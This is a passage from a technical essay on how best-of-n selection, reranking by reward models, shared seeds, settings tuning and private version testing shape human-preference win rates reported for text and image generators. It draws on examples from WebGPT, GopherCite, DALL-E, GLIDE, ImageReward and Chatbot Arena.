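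The paper's abstract reports results of 80% and 67%. These come from different systems. In one, the reward model chose the best of 64 answers from a supervised model, and in the other it chose the best of 16 from a model tuned by reinforcement learning. A user could have had both results only if the product switched systems according to the type of question. Menick and colleagues also chose 64 and 16 because those values did best in their own human ratings, apparently on the same questions. This lets some luck into the reported figures. WebGPT's way of choosing $n$, the number of answers, avoided this problem.

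For comparisons with human-written answers, the GopherCite paper reports preferences only for outputs selected by the reward model. Raters preferred GopherCite's answers to the reference answers in Natural Questions 49.5% of the time, and to top Reddit answers that contained links 42.9% of the time. So with this selection, GopherCite roughly matched people on short factual questions and did worse than them on explanations.

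GopherCite could also use its reward model to filter questions, replying "I don't know" if even the best answer scored below a threshold. When it attempted about 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its Natural Questions answers and more than 80% of its ELI5 answers passed both tests. This filtering is compatible with the deployment view, since users would see the refusals too, but only if the developer reports how often the system refuses.

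Human raters also judged LaMDA and Sparrow after the systems' own classifiers had filtered the replies. LaMDA ranks the replies that pass its safety threshold by how sensible, specific and interesting it predicts raters will find them, counting sensibleness three times as much as each of the others. Crowdworkers then rated the top reply for the same three qualities. The untuned model in the comparison also had a filter, which picked the best of 16 replies by probability and length. LaMDA and the untuned model therefore differed in their scorers as well as their weights. Thoppilan and colleagues credit "fine-tuning" with the improvement, but their fine-tuning includes training the classifiers that filter the replies. Readers who take the term to mean only a better generator will credit the generator with improvement that came partly from selection.

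For Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues had raters choose among three replies, one from the system under test and two from prompted models without a filter. One prompted model always searched the web and the other never did. Sparrow performed best when it combined reinforcement learning with selection among eight replies, and this version also best resisted raters who tried to make it break its rules. Selection raised the preference rate for prompted, supervised and tuned policies. Glaese and colleagues call reinforcement learning and selection complementary. In their tests, reinforcement learning mainly reduced rule-breaking, which may be why selection still helped a lot.

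These systems date from 2021 and 2022, so their scores don't measure how current models perform. How their developers chose what to show raters remains relevant because laboratories still use scoring models to choose among attempts.

### Laboratory announcements in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (February 2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The company used computing equivalent to 256 independent samples, and a learned scoring model chose the answer. Anthropic clearly disclosed that this method "isn't available in our newly-deployed model". The deployment argument therefore doesn't apply to that score, because customers did not get the system that produced it.

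Three months later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and reported two scores for each on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software faults described earlier. It obtained the higher scores with the same selection procedure it later used for Sonnet 4.5.

| Model | Without selection | With selection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% | 6.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% | 7.5 points |
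| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% | 4.8 points |

Anyone who mixes the columns will go badly wrong. Sonnet 4 with selection beats Sonnet 4.5 without it, which would suggest that the newer model was worse. In the other direction, going from 72.7% to 82.0% looks like an improvement of 9.3 points, when the like-for-like improvements are 4.5 points without selection and 1.8 with it. (Even these aren't pure training gains. Anthropic also changed the prompt and the amount of reasoning it allowed between the two releases.)

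Both launch announcements put the score without selection first and explain the selection procedure in notes at the end. The Claude 4 announcement omits the number of parallel attempts, and neither says whether customers can get the same procedure. For comparison, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab has described in detail its own system for SWE-bench, which writes 10 candidate repairs for each fault, keeps the three that pass the most model-written tests, and runs a dedicated selection step on those three.

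Developers can report results from several attempts without using a scorer, as two examples from 2026 show. According to *SWE-bench*, an outside summary of Anthropic's model card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model's 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified is an average over five trials with default sampling. Averaging reduces noise without discarding any attempts, so the result describes a typical attempt. In its September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave two scores on SRE-Bench, a test of working out how a program functions without its source code. The model solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. The higher number counts a task as solved if any of the four attempts succeeds, which can only be determined with an answer key. A user who received all four attempts would still have to find the right one. A scorer choosing among those four attempts could have added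 at most 11.2 points to the single-attempt score.

Undisclosed selection doesn't seem to have distorted reported scores much, at least on one benchmark. The research organisation Epoch AI compared developers' reported GPQA scores for a set of top models with its own results and found no significant differences. Its analysts noted that a developer could inflate such a score by taking a majority vote over many samples. The comparison could have missed a small inflation, and it covers automatic grading of right and wrong answers, not human preferences.

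Some customers may already be paying for parallel attempts. CodingFleet, a third-party site, lists GPT-5.5 Pro as "Flagship + parallel" at six times the price of GPT-5.5. If that description is accurate, a test of the Pro version for its customers should include the parallel attempts and state the higher price beside the result.

### What has to be true of the product

The deployment view depends on users getting the same $n$ as the judges did, and a win rate doesn't show whether they do. Suppose a company had tested WebGPT with 64 answers per question and then launched it with four to save money. On the estimates above, its win rate against the demonstrators would have fallen from 56% to about 45%, with no change to the policy or the reward model. The company's advertised claim that the system beats people would have been false for the version it sold.

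The product also needs to use the same scorer as the test. Running a scorer often takes little compute compared with generating the candidates. GopherCite's reward model had 7 billion parameters, while its policy had 280 billion, and Sparrow's reward models share most of their layers with its policy. A company under pressure to cut costs is therefore more likely to reduce $n$ than to drop the scorer. But it may well update the reward model after launch. Wen and colleagues found that two scorers with similar accuracy can produce quite different selection gains, so a new scorer needs a new test.

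Even if users get best-of-64, the same money might have bought them a single answer from a much better model, which is why Nakano and colleagues compared model sizes and values of $n$ together. Glaese and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning is a large one-time expense, while selection is expensive for every question. A research tool with a few hundred users might therefore reasonably rely on selection, but a chat service with a billion users would have strong reasons to train the improvement into the weights.

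When all of this holds, the win rate is a fair measure of the system, but it isn't evidence that training improved the policy. In GopherCite's results on Natural Questions, the policy tuned by reinforcement learning was about 10 points better than the supervised one when judged on first answers, but 5 points worse when judged on the best of 64. With only 115 questions the reversal may be chance, though the tuned policy's advantage also nearly vanished under selection in WebGPT. A product team able to generate 64 answers per question had no reason to prefer the tuned policy. Someone who planned to run the weights without the reward model, or with a single answer per question, had good reason to choose it, and the best-of-64 scores would have misled them.

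## The view that judges should see unselected outputs

Developers often publish a policy's weights without the reward model used to train it, so people who download the weights will use single outputs or add their own filter. They need to know how good the policy's outputs usually are and how often they go wrong, and the simplest way to find out is to show judges randomly drawn outputs. On this view, any claim about what training did to a policy must be based on unselected outputs.

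The main argument is that filtering shows judges a different distribution of outputs from the one the policy produces. With best-of-4, judges see an output from the lower half of the scorer's ranking only if all four candidates fall there, which happens for 6% of prompts. With best-of-64, this almost never happens, so the votes contain no information about half of what the policy produces.

Selecting outputs with the reward model can hide a real training gain. Suppose training cuts the share of botched answers from 20% to 5%, and the reward model scores every botched answer below every sound one. People who take single answers will see a quarter as many failures as before. With best-of-4 selection, judges would see a botched answer for 0.16% of prompts before training and 0.0006% after it, and a test with a few hundred prompts couldn't detect the difference. Applying the same filter to both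 policies doesn't help, because it removes the failures that the training was meant to prevent.

Using random outputs also requires no assumptions about the reward model, whose accuracy may change when the policy is tuned. Another laboratory can repeat the test with only the policy's weights, without access to the reward model.

Best-of-n differs from temperature, though the deployment view treats both as sampling rules. A temperature is a single number that applies to every prompt, whatever the outputs are. With best-of-n, the developer discards most of the finished outputs, based on a prediction of how judges will vote. This distinction works for most systems, but it is harder to maintain when a developer uses the same kind of prediction to choose the temperature.

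### Random draws from a pool of 5,000 images

In *HYPE*, Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) tested the realism of images from generative adversarial networks, the leading type of image generator at the time, by asking people to tell them from real ones. Each model produced 5,000 images, and the researchers drew at random from this pool for each evaluator. The real images came from a sample of 5,000 from the model's training data.

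In the simpler version of the test, 30 evaluators each looked at 50 generated and 50 real images with no time limit. The score is the share of images they mislabelled, so a model whose images people can't tell from real ones scores 50%. Evaluators first had to pass a qualifying test, and they earned two cents for each correct label.

With a large pool of images, a few that happen to be convincing can't determine the score. Zhou and colleagues wanted a sample large enough to capture the variety of a model's output, and they resampled the evaluators to check that the scores were stable. StyleGAN, the best of the models, scored 50.7% on faces 64 pixels wide but at most 27.6% on faces 1,024 pixels wide. Viewers who saw only its most convincing large faces could have concluded that it had solved the harder task too.

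### One prompt, one seed, two images

The Human Preference Score (HPS) was one of the three scorers in Xu and colleagues' best-of-64 experiment. In *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), who created the score, instead used it to choose training data and then tested the resulting policy on unselected images.

The researchers started with a public collection of Stable Diffusion images. Where one prompt had several images, they used HPS to pick the best and the worst, if these stood out clearly enough from the rest. This gave about 37,600 preferred and 21,100 non-preferred images. They added the words "Weird image." to the start of the non-preferred images' captions and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on the whole set, together with real images. The tuned model learned to associate that phrase with bad pictures, so the phrase can be used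 as a negative prompt to steer the model away from them during generation.

For the human test, Wu and colleagues drew 100 user-written prompts at random. Each model made one image per prompt from the same random seed, and five participants chose the image that better matched what the prompt's writer wanted. According to the paper, 72% of the tuned model's images received "more than 3 votes", against 28% of the original's. The threshold was almost certainly three votes or more, because the two figures add up to 100%, and a four-vote threshold would have counted pairs that split three to two for neither model. That would make 72% the share of prompts on which the tuned model won a majority.

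Taking the majority of five votes exaggerates a small advantage. If each vote had the same chance of going to the tuned model on every prompt, the model would win 72% of majorities with only 62% of single votes. Its share of single votes would be closer to 72% if participants mostly agreed with each other. With 100 prompts, the 72% also has a margin of error of about nine points.

Giving both models the same seed removes one source of luck from the comparison. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture, and the seed determines the noise. Two closely related models that start from the same noise often produce pictures with a similar layout, so a bad seed tends to hurt both. Using the same seed also stops a developer from picking a good seed for one model and a bad one for the other.

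It has a side effect on the win rate, though. Suppose the tuned policy's images are better by $\Delta$ standard deviations on average, and a judge's values for the two images of a pair have correlation $\rho$. In the normal model used earlier, the tuned policy wins with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

A training gain of 0.3 standard deviations gives a win rate of 58% when the draws are independent, 62% when their correlation $\rho$ is 0.5 and 68% when it is 0.8. The policy is equally good in all three cases, but variation shared by both draws cancels out in the comparison, so the same improvement decides more of the votes. A win rate from paired seeds therefore isn't comparable with one from separate seeds.

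Pairing outputs by seed leaves some problems unsolved. A developer could run the whole test with several seeds and report the best run, although nothing suggests that Wu and colleagues did. Sharing a seed also does little when the models have different designs, because the same noise leads to unrelated pictures. In text, two answers diverge as soon as their wording differs. A shared seed doesn't equalise the other settings either. In this test, only the tuned model used the negative prompt, so the 72% reflects the combined effect of the new weights and that prompt. Wu and colleagues also trained a control model without the HPS-labelled images, but they compared it with the tuned model only through example pictures.

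They also report that the tuned model helped most with images that had obvious faults, such as unnatural limbs, and had difficulty improving images that were already good. Strongly filtering both models' outputs would probably have removed many of the faulty images and made the training look less useful than it was.

### Chosen poems and random poems

In the most direct test of this view, people select the outputs. Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, gave OpenAI's language model GPT-2 the first two lines of poems by professional poets, including Angelou and Hermann Hesse. GPT-2 produced several poems from each opening. In one condition, they agreed on the best poem for each opening. In the other, they drew one at random from the same outputs, so any difference between the conditions comes from selection.

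They then showed pairs of poems to 185 people, who had to say which poem in each pair a human had written. Each participant judged ten pairs and could earn €0.50 for a correct answer. The participants identified 6.55 out of ten pairs correctly when the machine's poems were random draws, and 5.37 when the researchers had chosen them. Guessing would get 5. The result for random poems was clearly better than chance, but the result for chosen poems was not significantly so. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two conditions, but the statistics and the abstract agree.)

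The paper's subtitle is "experimental evidence that people cannot differentiate AI-generated from human-written poetry". That claim applies only to the chosen poems, and even for those the evidence is weak. The difference from chance had a p-value of 0.07, and the researchers' Bayesian analysis favoured, by less than two to one, the hypothesis that participants were guessing. Their first study, in which participants were right 50.2% of the time, can't support a claim about GPT-2 alone either, because the researchers chose all the machine's poems and untrained volunteers wrote the human ones.

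Selection had a smaller effect on what people liked. A separate group of 384 judges preferred GPT-2's poem to the poet's 33% of the time when it was a random draw and 38% when the researchers had chosen it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gap implies that a chosen poem would beat a random one about 55% of the time. By comparison, WebGPT's reward model achieved 68% when choosing from 64 candidates. Köbis and Mossink may have had fewer poems to choose from, or tastes that the judges didn't share. The study also used only ten pairs of poems, so if everyone in a condition read the same ten, a few unusually bad random poems could account for part of the difference.

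Random draws can also make a positive result more convincing. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), researchers requested 30 poems from a language model that had been through a poetry workshop, and gave it no instructions about style. Fifty readers each judged six poems picked at random, three by the model and three by established poets. They labelled 52% of the model's poems and 54% of the poets' as human, and were right 51% of the time overall. The study had too few readers to rule out a modest ability to tell the two apart, but the result can't be due to the researchers showing only the model's best work.

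For some kinds of text, unselected outputs are also what readers will encounter. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) tested Czech readers with machine-written continuations of poems. To represent what is likely to flood the internet, the study used continuations that resembled text people put online with minimal effort, and it states that these aren't the best AI can do. In this case, the deployment view and the case for unselected outputs lead to much the same test.

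### What published evaluations leave out

Nobody seems to know how often researchers select outputs before a human evaluation. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 papers on image generation, 20 of which included a human evaluation. Of those 20, 18 gave the number of samples, only four gave the number of ratings per sample, and none reported how well the raters agreed. The survey did not count how many papers stated whether the images were random draws.

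Otani and colleagues did not screen the images in their own evaluation of four image generators, and they said so. But their template for future papers has no entry for whether images were screened. Its entries cover the number of captions, the raters' qualifications and pay, the rating scale and several other details. A developer could complete it without mentioning that a reward model had chosen each image from 64 candidates.

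For text, *Better than Random* (Ruan, Pu and colleagues, 2024) looked at a random selection of 1,404 papers from three major conferences on language processing. In 270 of them, people had judged only part of the test set. About 61% of these papers said the researchers had picked that part at random, and the other 39% did not explain how they had picked it. These figures concern which questions the judges saw, not which of several answers to each question. They are still discouraging, because choosing the questions is the more familiar problem and many papers did not explain even that.

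Even with random sampling, researchers can influence the result if nobody knows how many samples they drew. Ruan and colleagues drew five random subsets from each of 16 datasets with existing human ratings. In 87.5% of the datasets, the ranking of the systems changed from one subset to another. A researcher could keep drawing samples until the preferred system ranked first and then truthfully call the final sample random.

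One proposed remedy replaces random sampling of questions with a program that predicts how well the systems' outputs will rate on each question. The program groups the questions from low to high predicted rating and picks one from each group, avoiding near-duplicates. Repeated runs gave the same ranking accuracy, so there is little to gain from drawing another set. Unlike best-of-n, which keeps only the outputs predicted to be best, the program uses predicted quality to cover the whole range.

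Random draws add noise because a good policy sometimes produces a bad output, so an evaluation that uses one random output per prompt needs enough prompts to average out that noise. In Otani and colleagues' data, rankings of the four image generators were consistent only with more than 100 prompts.

### Users who choose for themselves

One objection is that many people generate several outputs and keep the one they like. The data behind HPS consist of 25,205 such choices, which Wu and colleagues collected from a chat server where people typed prompts to a Stable Diffusion bot. For 94% of the prompts, the bot returned four images, and the user picked one to refine. They note that users usually need to "cherry-pick results" to avoid malformed faces and limbs. A test with one random image per prompt would underestimate how useful the model was to these users.

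Comparing unselected outputs could also rank two policies in the wrong order. Suppose policy A's images have an average value of 0 to a user, with a standard deviation of 1, while policy B's average 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the user sees one image from each, they prefer B's 61% of the time. If they see four from each and keep the best, the favourite from A has an average value of 1.03 and the favourite from B only 0.81. Someone who always looks at four images should therefore choose A. This matters especially for tuned policies, because tuning often makes outputs more alike.

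The objection doesn't justify letting the developer's scorer choose, though, because a scorer is a poor substitute for the user. HPS identified the image the user had picked for 43.5% of test prompts, compared with 42.0% for human participants and 26.1% for guessing. At HPS's measured rate of agreement with people, the normal model predicts that using it to choose from four images yields a gain of only about 0.34 standard deviations, a third of what users gain by choosing for themselves.

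Showing judges four random images from each policy and letting them pick their favourite would match real use more closely. The outputs would still be unselected, since the developer wouldn't have filtered them. This method works less well for long answers, which take time to read, and for factual ones, where users may not know which of four answers is correct. For a question about drug doses, the quality of a single random answer is probably more useful to know.

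### Selection before the draw

A harder problem is that developers can select at an earlier stage. They can try many settings or many versions of a model, keep the one that people like best and then draw its outputs at random. The judges then see unselected outputs, even though the developers selected the policy that produced them.

A single setting can greatly change how a model scores with human judges. StyleGAN scored 27.6% on large faces with the *truncation trick*, which pulls each image's random starting point towards the average, making the faces more typical and less varied. The same weights scored 19.0% without it. Truncation worsened StyleGAN's score from 4.4 to 13.8 (lower is better) on an automatic measure that compares whole collections of images and therefore penalises a lack of variety. People who judge one face at a time have little chance to notice that the faces have become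 more alike. Zhou and colleagues reported both versions and used a published truncation value, so they did not tune the setting to their own test. Truncation made no reliable difference for BigGAN, another model they tested.

A developer can also tune settings with a model of human judgement. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes unCLIP, the OpenAI system behind DALL-E 2. It first turns a caption into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarises the intended picture, and then turns the embedding into an image. To test whether the first step was worthwhile, the team compared unCLIP with a simpler model that skipped it. They chose each model's sampling settings by comparing a range of options with what they call a "human evaluation proxy model". People then preferred unCLIP's images 57.0% of the time for realism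 and 53.1% for matching the caption, each with a margin of error of about three points. The team tuned both models the same way, so the comparison is reasonable. However, the figures describe the models at settings chosen for their predicted appeal to human judges, and other settings might give a different gap.

unCLIP also has a filter inside it. One version draws two embeddings for each caption and keeps the one that better matches the caption according to CLIP, a model that measures how well images and texts fit together. (OpenAI had earlier used CLIP to rerank finished pictures from the first DALL-E.) This is best-of-2, but it happens before any picture exists. Another version does without the second draw. Ramesh and colleagues trained it to produce an embedding with a requested degree of match and then always request one from the top half of the range. The effect is similar, but there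 are no rejected candidates. Anyone who wants to show judges an "unselected" unCLIP image has to decide whether to switch these steps off. Leaving them on seems right if everyone who runs the model will have them, but then the claim is about the model with CLIP's help.

A method can appear better than others only because it was tuned more. *Min-p*, a method for sampling text, excludes a possible next word if its probability is too small a fraction of the most likely word's. Its inventors reported in 2024 that it improved both quality and diversity. In *Turning Down the Heat*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the evidence and found that min-p did not beat older methods on the original benchmarks when each method got the same number of settings to try. They also concluded that the original human evaluation had omitted some of the data, and that the full data showed no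 advantage for min-p.

The optimizer's curse applies to settings as well as outputs, and it grows with the number of tries. If every setting is equally good, the highest-scoring of 20 will on average appear 1.87 standard errors better than it is, and the highest-scoring of five will appear 1.16 better. A method that gets 20 tries against a rival's five therefore starts with a lead of about 0.7 standard errors.

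The same argument applies to versions of a model. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that a few large companies could test many private versions there before deciding which to release, and that Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The researchers argued that this inflated the companies' rankings. The arena's operators disputed this, saying that they published scores only for released models, that any developer could submit versions for testing, and that versions differ in quality, so a developer who picks the highest-scoring one isn't simply picking the luckiest.

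Both sides are partly right, because private testing can both inflate a score through luck and identify a version that people prefer. If 27 versions were equally good and each received 1,000 votes, the highest measured win rate would average about 53% when the true rate was 50%. Votes collected after the choice remove this error, so the arena's defence works to the extent that the published score is based on them. If the versions differ, the winner is one that the arena's visitors like better, and new votes will confirm it. Users who share the visitors' tastes then benefit, provided the company releases the version it tested.

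Fresh votes on random outputs can give a fair measure of the released version, but they can't show that one company's training method is better than another's if one company picked the best of 27 versions and the other submitted its only one.

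## The view that every system should get the same selection

On this view, a developer may show judges selected outputs as long as the rival's outputs go through the same filter, since giving both sides the same number of tries removes the unfairness. The main argument for this comes from comparing a policy with itself. When only one side showed the best of 64 images, ImageReward's picks won more than 70% of the time. If both sides show the best of $n$, each wins half the time, however large $n$ is and however poor the scorer.

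Under a stricter version of this view, when the two sides can't be made equal, the developer should leave the advantage with the rival so that nobody can attribute the developer's win to selection.

### DALL-E against DF-GAN

*Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DALL-E, OpenAI's first system for turning captions into pictures, and compared it with an earlier generator, DF-GAN. The test captions came from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs on which DF-GAN had been trained. For each of 1,000 captions, five workers compared one picture from each model. The majority found DALL-E's picture more realistic for 90.0% of the captions and a better match for 93.3%.

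Unless the paper states otherwise, the samples used for "both qualitative and quantitative results" are the best of 512, as ranked by CLIP. The human study appears among the quantitative results, and its description includes the sampling temperature but no exception to this rule. According to an appendix, the team generated "one sample image per model per caption", which could mean either a single draw or the one image selected from 512. The more natural reading is that workers saw DALL-E's best of 512.

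The paper mentions no reranking for DF-GAN. CLIP can score any picture against any caption, so the team could have given DF-GAN 512 tries as well. Even 32 might have been enough to show whether reranking mattered, since two automatic measures of DALL-E's picture quality improved quickly up to 32 candidates and more slowly after that. The paper says the team did no "manual cherrypicking" of captions or samples. Like WebGPT's caption, this is accurate, because the wording excludes only selection by hand and a program selected the samples.

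### GLIDE's three conditions

Later that year, OpenAI researchers measured how much reranking had helped DALL-E. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) compared DALL-E with a newer model, also called GLIDE, trained with about the same amount of computing. Judges saw two pictures and chose the more realistic one or the one that better matched the caption. Each figure below is GLIDE's win rate over 1,000 comparisons, with ties counted as half a win.

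| Condition | DALL-E's temperature | Realism | Caption match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 1.0 | 91% | 83% |
| No reranking | 0.85 | 84% | 80% |
| DALL-E reranked | 1.0 | 89% | 71% |
| DALL-E reranked | 0.85 | 87% | 69% |
| DALL-E reranked, GLIDE blurred | 1.0 | 72% | 63% |
| DALL-E reranked, GLIDE blurred | 0.85 | 66% | 61% |

DALL-E compresses pictures into a 32-by-32 grid of codes and then rebuilds them, which loses fine detail. For the last condition, the researchers passed GLIDE's pictures through the same compression, which blurred them and removed GLIDE's advantage in sharpness.

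Reranking DALL-E's pictures with CLIP cut GLIDE's win rate on caption match by 12 points at one temperature and 11 at the other. On realism, GLIDE's win rate fell by 2 points at the higher temperature and rose by 3 at the lower one, differences small enough that they could be chance. CLIP measures whether a picture fits its caption, so reranking improved caption match and did little or nothing for realism. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the results at temperature 1.0 imply that reranked DALL-E pictures would beat unselected ones 67% of the time on caption match but only 55% on realism.

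These figures also give a rough idea of how DALL-E would have done against DF-GAN without reranking. If DALL-E's share of the vote was the same for every caption, winning 93.3% of five-vote majorities on caption match would take about 79% of single votes. Subtracting the advantage that reranking gave DALL-E in the GLIDE test leaves about 65%. For realism, the same method converts 90.0% of majorities to 75% of single votes, which falls to 71% without reranking. These estimates could be fairly inaccurate, because the two studies used different judges and may have used different numbers of candidates. DALL-E would probably still have won both comparisons, but its lead would have shrunk more on caption match, where the paper had reported the larger lead.

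GLIDE won under all six settings, so its advantage over DALL-E can't come from selection. The paper's introduction reports 87% for realism and 69% for caption match, both from a condition where only DALL-E had reranking. Winning under that condition is good evidence that GLIDE is the better model, but weaker evidence of how much better, because the margin depends on how much reranking helped DALL-E. A loss would have been hard to interpret, since reranking alone might have caused it.

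### One draw against the best of five

*VQGAN-CLIP*, by Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), reports a comparison with the same kind of handicap. Their method needs no new training. It starts with random pixels and changes the picture over 400 steps, each time in a direction that CLIP rates as closer to the prompt. People rated how well pictures matched 12 prompts, on a scale from 1 to 5. The rivals were minDALL-E, an independent imitation of DALL-E, and two versions of the public GLIDE model. The raters saw a "cherry-picked best-of-five" from each rival, but VQGAN-CLIP's only draw. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6, and the rivals between 2.3 and 3.3.

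A fairer choice of outputs probably would not have changed that order, since the rivals already had the advantage. But giving the rivals more tries protects only against unequal selection of outputs. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves, drawing on their experience with these models, although they did not know how the models would handle these particular prompts. The GLIDE models were also much smaller than the one that had beaten DALL-E, because OpenAI had released only a reduced version, trained on filtered data, and had refused the researchers access to the full one. The best of five pictures from a small model may still be worse than one picture from a large model.

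VQGAN-CLIP uses the 400 steps of each attempt to search for a picture that CLIP scores highly, so its single draw isn't unselected in the usual sense either. The human raters judged how well pictures matched their prompts, which is also what CLIP measures.

### The best of ten from every model

Xu and colleagues gave every system the same number of tries when they compared six image generators. For each of 100 prompts from real users, they generated ten images with each model and kept the best one. The researchers themselves then ranked the six remaining images for each prompt. Openjourney, a descendant of Stable Diffusion, won most often, followed by Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DALL-E 2.

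The paper says "we first pick the best image out of 10 outputs" but doesn't state who or what picked it. It may have been the researchers or ImageReward. This matters because the study was meant to show that ImageReward's average scores rank models as people do. ImageReward's ranking matched the human one perfectly, while CLIP's had a rank correlation of 0.60 with it. If ImageReward chose the images, its ranking was tested against human judgments of the images it had scored highest.

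The test of the policy tuned with ReFL has the same ambiguity. According to the paper, the human evaluation was "consistent with" the earlier procedure and with the labelling of the training data, in which annotators sorted several images for one prompt. That could mean that annotators saw the best of ten images from each model, or only that they ranked images by the same rules. Xu and colleagues' conference slides mention only the sorting. The tuned policy beat the untuned one 58.8% of the time on users' prompts and 58.5% on benchmark prompts.

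Several details favour the reading without selection. The paper presents ReFL as a way to get good images in a "single or very few trials", and its example pictures from the tuned policy are single generations. The appendix experiment, which compared tuned images with best-of-64 selections, gave the tuned policy almost the same win rate, 58.4%, the figure Xu and colleagues also give on their project page. The untuned policy's images in that experiment had an average ImageReward score of 0.11, close to the same model's average of 0.13 across all its outputs in the six-model study. If ImageReward had picked the best of ten, the average would have been about 0.9. So ImageReward almost certainly did not choose the baseline images in the appendix, and probably did not in the main test either.

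Under any of these readings, the result can support a claim that training helped, because both systems got the same selection. The size of the gain is less certain. The normal model can convert the observed 58.8% into an estimated win rate for single random images, but the estimate depends on who picked the images and on whether tuning made their quality less varied.

| What annotators saw from both policies | Implied single-image win rate, equal spread | Implied single-image win rate, tuned spread 30% smaller |
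|---|---|---|
| One random image | 59% | 59% |
| Best of ten, picked by ImageReward | 58% | 65% |
| Best of ten, picked by someone with the judge's exact taste | 55% | 69% |

In the equal-spread column, selection by a perfect picker exaggerates the gain. The best of ten images varies less from prompt to prompt than a random image does, so a small improvement decides more votes. In the other column, selection understates the gain because it helps the more varied policy more. To win 58.8% of the time after both sides were filtered, the tuned policy must have had a larger lead before filtering.

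### How an equal filter can reverse the order

The smaller spread can reverse the order, as it did in the earlier example of users choosing from four images. Suppose the untuned policy's outputs have an average judge value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and tuning raises the average to 0.3 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.7. This time the same scorer filters both policies' outputs, and its correlation with the judge is 0.46, as for ImageReward.

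Selection adds 0.46 times the policy's standard deviation times the average of $M$, the highest of $n$ standard normal draws. The tuned policy's lead is therefore

$$0.3 - 0.46\,(1 - 0.7)\,\mathbb{E}[M] = 0.3 - 0.138\,\mathbb{E}[M]$$

| Candidates for each side, $n$ | Tuned policy, average value | Untuned policy, average value | Tuned policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 60% |
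| 10 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 53% |
| 64 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 49% |

Both policies go through the same filter throughout. The tuned policy is clearly better at $n=1$, but the gap has nearly closed by $n=10$, and the untuned policy overtakes it a little above 40 candidates. The untuned policy's lead at $n=64$ is so small that a study of ordinary size would find a tie. A developer who ran only that study would conclude that the training had achieved nothing, when it had made a single output noticeably better.

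The example favors the tuned policy by assuming that the scorer ranks both policies' outputs equally well. The tuned policy's outputs are more similar in quality, which makes them harder to rank. If the scorer's errors are the same size for both policies, its correlation with the judge drops to 0.34 on the tuned policy's outputs. The other policy then overtakes the tuned policy at eight candidates, and the tuned policy wins only 42% of the time at $n=64$.

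A better scorer also reverses the order with fewer candidates, because it finds more of the untuned policy's rare excellent outputs. A perfect scorer would reverse it with four. But if tuning had reduced the standard deviation only to 0.9, the original scorer would need billions of candidates to reverse the order.

### Does tuning really reduce the spread?

The training objective itself gives some reason to expect less variety. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, start from its exact solution. In the notation used earlier, with $\tau$ as the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the best possible policy is

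$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\tau}$$

The exponential raises the probability of high-scoring outputs. As $\tau$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the output with the highest score. With a moderate penalty, the effect depends on how the scores are distributed. If they are normally distributed, the formula raises their average and leaves their standard deviation unchanged. The spread shrinks if many outputs score near a ceiling.

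Training can also lose variety in a way that the exact solution doesn't show. The penalty acts only on outputs that the policy still produces, so once the policy stops drawing a certain kind of picture, nothing pushes it back towards that kind. When Liu and colleagues tracked an image model during reinforcement learning, the range of pictures it drew for a prompt shrank steadily.

Language models show a similar trade-off. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) compared ten outputs per prompt from Llama-3-8B before and after alignment training. The outputs from before training fell into 3.15 times as many groups with distinct meanings, while the average quality score was 5.95 times as high after training. But how much variety is lost depends on the training method. In *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion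 Fine-tuning* (2025), the model tuned with PPO, a standard algorithm, produced the least varied images for all four animals in the test. A method called LOOP achieved the highest scores and kept much more variety.

These studies measure how much the outputs differ from each other, while the worked example is about how much they differ in quality. The two are related, since ten nearly identical pictures give a scorer little to choose from, but ten very different pictures could all be equally good. None of the three measurements shows that tuning typically reduces the spread in judged quality by 30%.

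More direct evidence comes from tests with right and wrong answers. Researchers often report *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra with four attempts. Pass@k works like best-of-n with a perfect scorer. Suppose an untrained model solves one of a test's two problems 30% of the time and the other 5% of the time. Training raises its success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers its rate on the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the untrained one 17.5%. With 64 attempts, the trained model reaches only 50%, while the untrained one reaches 98%.

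*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that base models already found correct answers within 128 or 1,024 attempts. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), the earlier study found that standard reinforcement learning often raised success on the first attempt but did not widen the range of problems solved in many attempts, and sometimes narrowed it. GopherCite's supervised policy may have overtaken the tuned one at best-of-64 for a similar reason.

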